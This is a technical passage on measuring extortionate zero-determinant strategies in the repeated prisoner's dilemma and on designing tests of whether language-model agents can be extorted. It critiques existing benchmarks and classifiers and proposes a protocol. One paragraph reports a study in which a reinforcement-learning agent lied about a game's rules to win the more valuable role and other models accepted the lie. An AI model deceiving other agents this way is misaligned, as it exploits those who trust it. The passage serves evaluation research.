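With the standard payoffs, the misfit simplifies to (3p₁ − 2p₂ − 2p₃ − 1)²/17 + p₄². A player looks extortionate if its misfit is small and its χ is above 1, though Knight and colleagues set no fixed threshold for "small". The table applies the formulas to the exact probabilities of five strategies.

| Strategy | Cooperates after cc, cd, dc, dd | Misfit | Best-fitting χ |
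|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner, χ = 3 | 11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Cooperates at random, 64% | 0.64, 0.64, 0.64, 0.64 | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| Grudging tit-for-tat | 0.8, 0, 0.8, 0 | 0.002 | 1.59 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1.24 | 16.00 |

The random player has the same cooperation rate and payoff as the extortioner against a full cooperator, but its large misfit distinguishes it from the extortioner. Win-stay lose-shift has a χ of 16, but this value is meaningless because the fit is so poor.

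Grudging tit-for-tat is harder to classify. It does not enforce an exact line, but its misfit is tiny, and the fitted χ of 1.59 lies between the ratios it achieves against a full cooperator and a coin-tosser. Someone worried about exploitation would probably be right to count it as an extortioner.

The estimates can be wrong when some outcomes never occur. For example, a full cooperator never defects, so a match against one contains no evidence about p₂ and p₄. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the player's overall cooperation rate. For the χ = 3 extortioner, this gives a misfit of 0.41, not much below the random player's 0.56. The method is therefore least reliable in the matches where an extortioner scores highest. Knight and colleagues suggest measuring players in a noisy environment instead, where errors produce the missing outcomes.

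Noise causes a different problem because the fit assumes that the baseline κ equals P. At an execution error rate of 10%, the strongest possible extortion strategy with χ = 3 has a baseline of 1.65. Fitting its actual cooperation probabilities gives a small misfit of 0.011 but underestimates χ as 1.9. Fitting the general ZD condition, which has an extra constant, would recover the correct value of 3.

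### What the method found among 204 strategies

To check the method, Knight and colleagues ran each 2,000-round match 60 times. They recovered a χ of 3.002 for the extortioner with χ = 3 and 10.007 for one with χ = 10.

In Knight and colleagues' tournament of 204 strategies, the χ = 3 extortioner averaged 1.81 points per round and came 202nd by total score. About 69% of its rounds were mutual defection. The highest-scoring strategy, which an automated search had trained to score well, averaged 2.94. Its typical misfit and χ were close to those of unconditional cooperation, but its play fitted extortion better against weaker strategies. Knight and colleagues conclude that the best strategies extort weak opponents and cooperate with strong ones.

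The misfit alone cannot support this conclusion. A player stuck in mutual defection has a measured cooperation rate near zero after every outcome, and the always-defect strategy has a misfit of only 0.06. Tit-for-tat would therefore seem to fit extortion well in a match against a defector. Knight and colleagues report frequent mutual defection between the top strategies and the very weakest ones. Showing selective extortion would require a χ above 1 in those matches, along with payoffs above the mutual defection level.

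### How many rounds it takes to tell χ = 3 from χ = 1

After mutual cooperation, a ZD strategy with χ = 1 and a baseline of P, such as tit-for-tat, never defects, while an extortioner defects with probability 2φ(χ − 1), which is 2/13 for χ = 3 and φ = 1/26. Without errors, a single defection after mutual cooperation therefore rules out χ = 1. If no defection occurs, an observer needs 18 mutually cooperative rounds to rule out this extortioner with 95% confidence, since (11/13)¹⁸ is just under 0.05.

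The number of rounds required depends heavily on the scale φ. It falls to 9 at φ = 1/13, the largest possible value for χ = 3, and rises to 194 at φ = 1/260. Mild extortion is also harder to detect, and takes 77 rounds at χ = 1.5 and φ = 1/26.

With 10% execution errors, a single defection can't distinguish an extortioner from tit-for-tat. After mutual cooperation, tit-for-tat defects 10% of the time and the χ = 3 extortioner 21%. To keep the rates of false alarms and missed extortioners at 5% each, the agent's partner needs about 120 rounds that follow mutual cooperation. A partner that always tries to cooperate would have to play about 190 rounds in total to get that many. The earlier estimate was only about 30 rounds because it assumed an observer who knows both candidate strategies exactly. Such an observer can also use the agent's reactions to other outcomes and stop once the evidence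 is strong.

Measuring χ takes many more rounds than ruling out χ = 1. Against a partner that tosses a coin each round, so that all four outcomes occur, the standard error of the fitted χ is roughly 16.6/√n after n rounds. Reducing it to 0.5 takes about 1,100 rounds, or 140 ten-round matches if the extortioner opens with defection. Reactions are better than scores for pooling short matches like these because the opening move does not distort reactions.

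### Opponent panels without an extortioner

Affonso had 25 models play the prisoner's dilemma against 13 fixed opponents: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, Grim, win-stay lose-shift, generous tit-for-tat, suspicious tit-for-tat, reverse tit-for-tat, a random player, a mirror, an anti-mirror, a program that punishes for longer each time, and one that plays its opponent's most common past move. None of them is an extortioner. The mirror, tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat all copy the opponent's last move, so they enforce equal long-run scores.

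This panel can still reveal some weaknesses, since a model that keeps cooperating with an opponent that always defects is plainly exploitable. But the panel has no opponent that rewards cooperation just enough to make unequal terms worth accepting. A model that refuses to be exploited outright might accept such terms, and the panel would not detect this.

Affonso released the round-by-round records, so anyone could estimate how each model reacts to the four outcomes. However, there is little data for the frontier models. Claude Opus 4.6 has only 179 recorded decisions after an opponent's defection, spread over several different games.

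A panel can be much narrower than this. The benchmark in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* asks language models to predict from a program's code whether it will cooperate, and counts a program as cooperative if it cooperates in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. This is a reasonable test of whether a model understands code, and the best model was right 88% of the time. But always cooperate, tit-for-tat and Grim all count as cooperative, though they differ greatly in how far an opponent can exploit them. Even the χ = 3 extortioner would count as cooperative in 22% of runs if it opened with cooperation.

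### Classifiers with no label for extortion

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to recognise four strategies from ten-round matches: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. They applied it to language models and kept only predictions with a probability above 0.9. The network must divide its probability among these four labels, so an extortioner would be either mislabelled or excluded from the analysis. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that the labels cannot capture hybrid strategies.

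A later study by many of the same researchers, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, is more careful. It first checks whether a match fits any of the four rules exactly and counts how many rounds break the nearest rule. A neural network assigns the label when several rules fit or none do. The study treats the labels only as resemblances, which is justified because about 95% of its tit-for-tat labels and 97% of its win-stay lose-shift labels went to matches that fitted none of the rules.

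The next table applies these schemes to the χ = 3 extortioner with φ = 1/26. The second and third columns give its long-run chance of cooperating after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected, the two rates Affonso uses to sort models into types. The last column gives the nearest of the four rules and the share of rounds in which the extortioner breaks it, ignoring the opening move.

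| Extortioner's partner | After cooperation | After defection | Affonso's type | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 64% | no cases | undetermined | Win-stay lose-shift, 20% |
| Forgiver | 54% | 13% | Moderate reciprocator | Tit-for-tat, 35% |
| Toss a coin each round | 44% | 15% | Moderate reciprocator | Always defect, 29% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 27% | 18% | Weak reciprocator | Always defect, 21% |
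| Always defect | no cases | 0% | undetermined | Always defect, 0% |

One fixed strategy resembles three different rules, depending on its partner. The first row is the most misleading. Against a full cooperator, the extortioner tends to repeat its last move, much as win-stay lose-shift does after earning 3 or 5 points, so a classifier would probably label it a partner strategy in the matches where it extorts most successfully. The label "moderate reciprocator" would not warn of extortion either, since GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek R1 have the same label.

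### A protocol for testing an agent

A test of whether an agent would give in to extortion needs extortioners with a range of extortion factors, such as χ = 1.1, 1.5, 3 and 10, each with at least two values of the scale parameter φ. The choice of φ can change where on the enforced line the agent ends up and how easily it can notice that cooperating raises its score.

The opponents should also include a program that searches for the best way to exploit the agent. If the agent reacts only to the last round, one of the 16 memory-one strategies that never randomise is always a best reply. The tester can estimate how often the agent cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, calculate what each of the 16 strategies would earn, and have the best one play the agent. Testing only with an opponent that always defects can miss a weakness. For example, generous tit-for-tat with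 q = 0.4 cooperates after 40% of its opponent's defections. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always defecting against it earns an average of 2.6 points per round, less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation, but alternating between cooperation and defection earns 3.1.

| Opponent of generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.4 | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|
| Extortioner, χ = 3, φ = 1/26 | 2.81 |
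| Extortioner, χ = 3, φ = 1/13 | 2.87 |
| Extortioner, χ = 1.5, φ = 1/7 | 2.99 |
| Extortioner, χ = 1.1, φ = 5/27 | 3.01 |
| Alternates between cooperating and defecting | 3.10 |

This agent would have passed a test that used only the χ = 3 extortioners. The mildest extortioner barely profits, and simple alternation, the best reply, earns more than any of the extortioners.

Testing an agent with a longer memory would require training an opponent to exploit it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples from a game in which two agents divide ten coins that are worth more to one of them. An agent trained by reinforcement learning lied about the rules to claim the more valuable role, and GPT-5 Nano and GPT-OSS 120B each accepted the claim in a published transcript. These transcripts show that training can find exploits that aren't on any list of classic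 strategies, but two transcripts are too few to show how often this one works.

Interpreting the results requires two kinds of control. The first is a generous ZD strategy for each extortioner, with the same χ, as Hilbe and colleagues used with people. An agent that defects against everyone is safe from extortion, but its results against the generous strategies would show how much payoff it loses by defecting. The second is a random player that cooperates as often as the extortioner does but ignores the agent's moves. Defecting is the best reply to this player, so an agent that cooperates equally with both is not responding to the extortioner's incentives. SODE, the 2026 study of small models, included the first kind of control but not the second.

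The matches should vary in length, for example 10, 30, 100 and 500 rounds, because people gave in to extortion only in long matches. Some prompts should state the number of rounds and others only the chance of continuing, δ. If the game ends at random, the extortioner needs cooperation probabilities corrected for δ. Execution error rates of 0%, 1%, 5% and 10% would cover the range in current studies. The mildest extortion is impossible in short or noisy games, so some combinations of extortion strength, match length and error rate cannot be tested.

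The prompt's wording and units also affect the result. Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number changes neither the incentives nor the extortion factor. Yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across ten such multiples. The other four models' rates varied by 8 to 24 percentage points. A result from a single set of payoffs may therefore not hold for the same game in other units.

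For each opponent, the report should give the agent's cooperation rate, payoff gap, shortfall and regret, along with the opponent's gain from extorting. Regret is usually the hardest of these to obtain, but the tester can calculate it here because they wrote the fixed opponents and can work out the best reply to each. Any averages over all opponents should come after the individual results, because they can hide the result for a single extortioner.

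### How many matches the protocol needs

The number of matches needed depends on how consistent the agent is. If it always cooperates with the χ = 3 extortioner, the extortioner's average payoff over a 30-round match has a standard deviation of about 0.33. About a dozen matches then reduce the standard error to 0.1, which is easily small enough to detect a gain of 0.73.

Now suppose the agent cooperates throughout half of its matches and defects throughout the other half. The extortioner earns about 3.73 in the first kind of match and 1 in the second, so the standard deviation between matches is 1.36. Getting the standard error down to 0.1 now takes about 190 matches, and making the matches longer would not reduce that number. Language models can behave this way, so uncertainty should be calculated across matches rather than rounds. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across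 languages* resamples whole matches for this reason.

The tester should use one set of matches to find the opponent that best exploits the agent, and a fresh set to measure that opponent's gain. Among dozens of opponents, the one with the highest measured payoff will often be ahead partly by luck.

A game with Claude Opus 4.6 cost Affonso about $0.15 on average, and most games had ten rounds, so 190 short matches would cost around $30. If every prompt repeats the full history, a 500-round match would cost more than 50 times as much as a ten-round match, because it has 50 times as many prompts and they are much longer on average. It would make sense to run most conditions at 10 and 30 rounds and use 500-round matches only for a few extortioners and their controls.

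### Do real opponents play this way?

An opponent can hold out for an unequal share without using the exact probabilities of a ZD strategy, which few real opponents will probably ever use. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* points out that this conflict over shares was known long before Press and Dyson. According to the folk theorem, a classic result in game theory, a long enough repeated game has many equilibria, and one player does better than the other in most of them. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, many of the people who could replace their partner behaved extortionately without being given a formula.

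The objection does limit what the test can predict. An opponent that wants a high score may have no reason to extort, for example against one of Chen and Fu's unbending strategies. So even if extortion is profitable in the test, it doesn't follow that anyone will extort the agent after deployment.

The test gives a lower bound on what an opponent could gain. If a fixed program that remembers one round averages 3.5 points against an agent, then any opponent able to run that program can get at least half a point more per round than it would from mutual cooperation under the same conditions. A more sophisticated opponent might gain more, so passing the test shows only that the agent is safe from the opponents it faced, unless the tester can prove that it plays a partner strategy.
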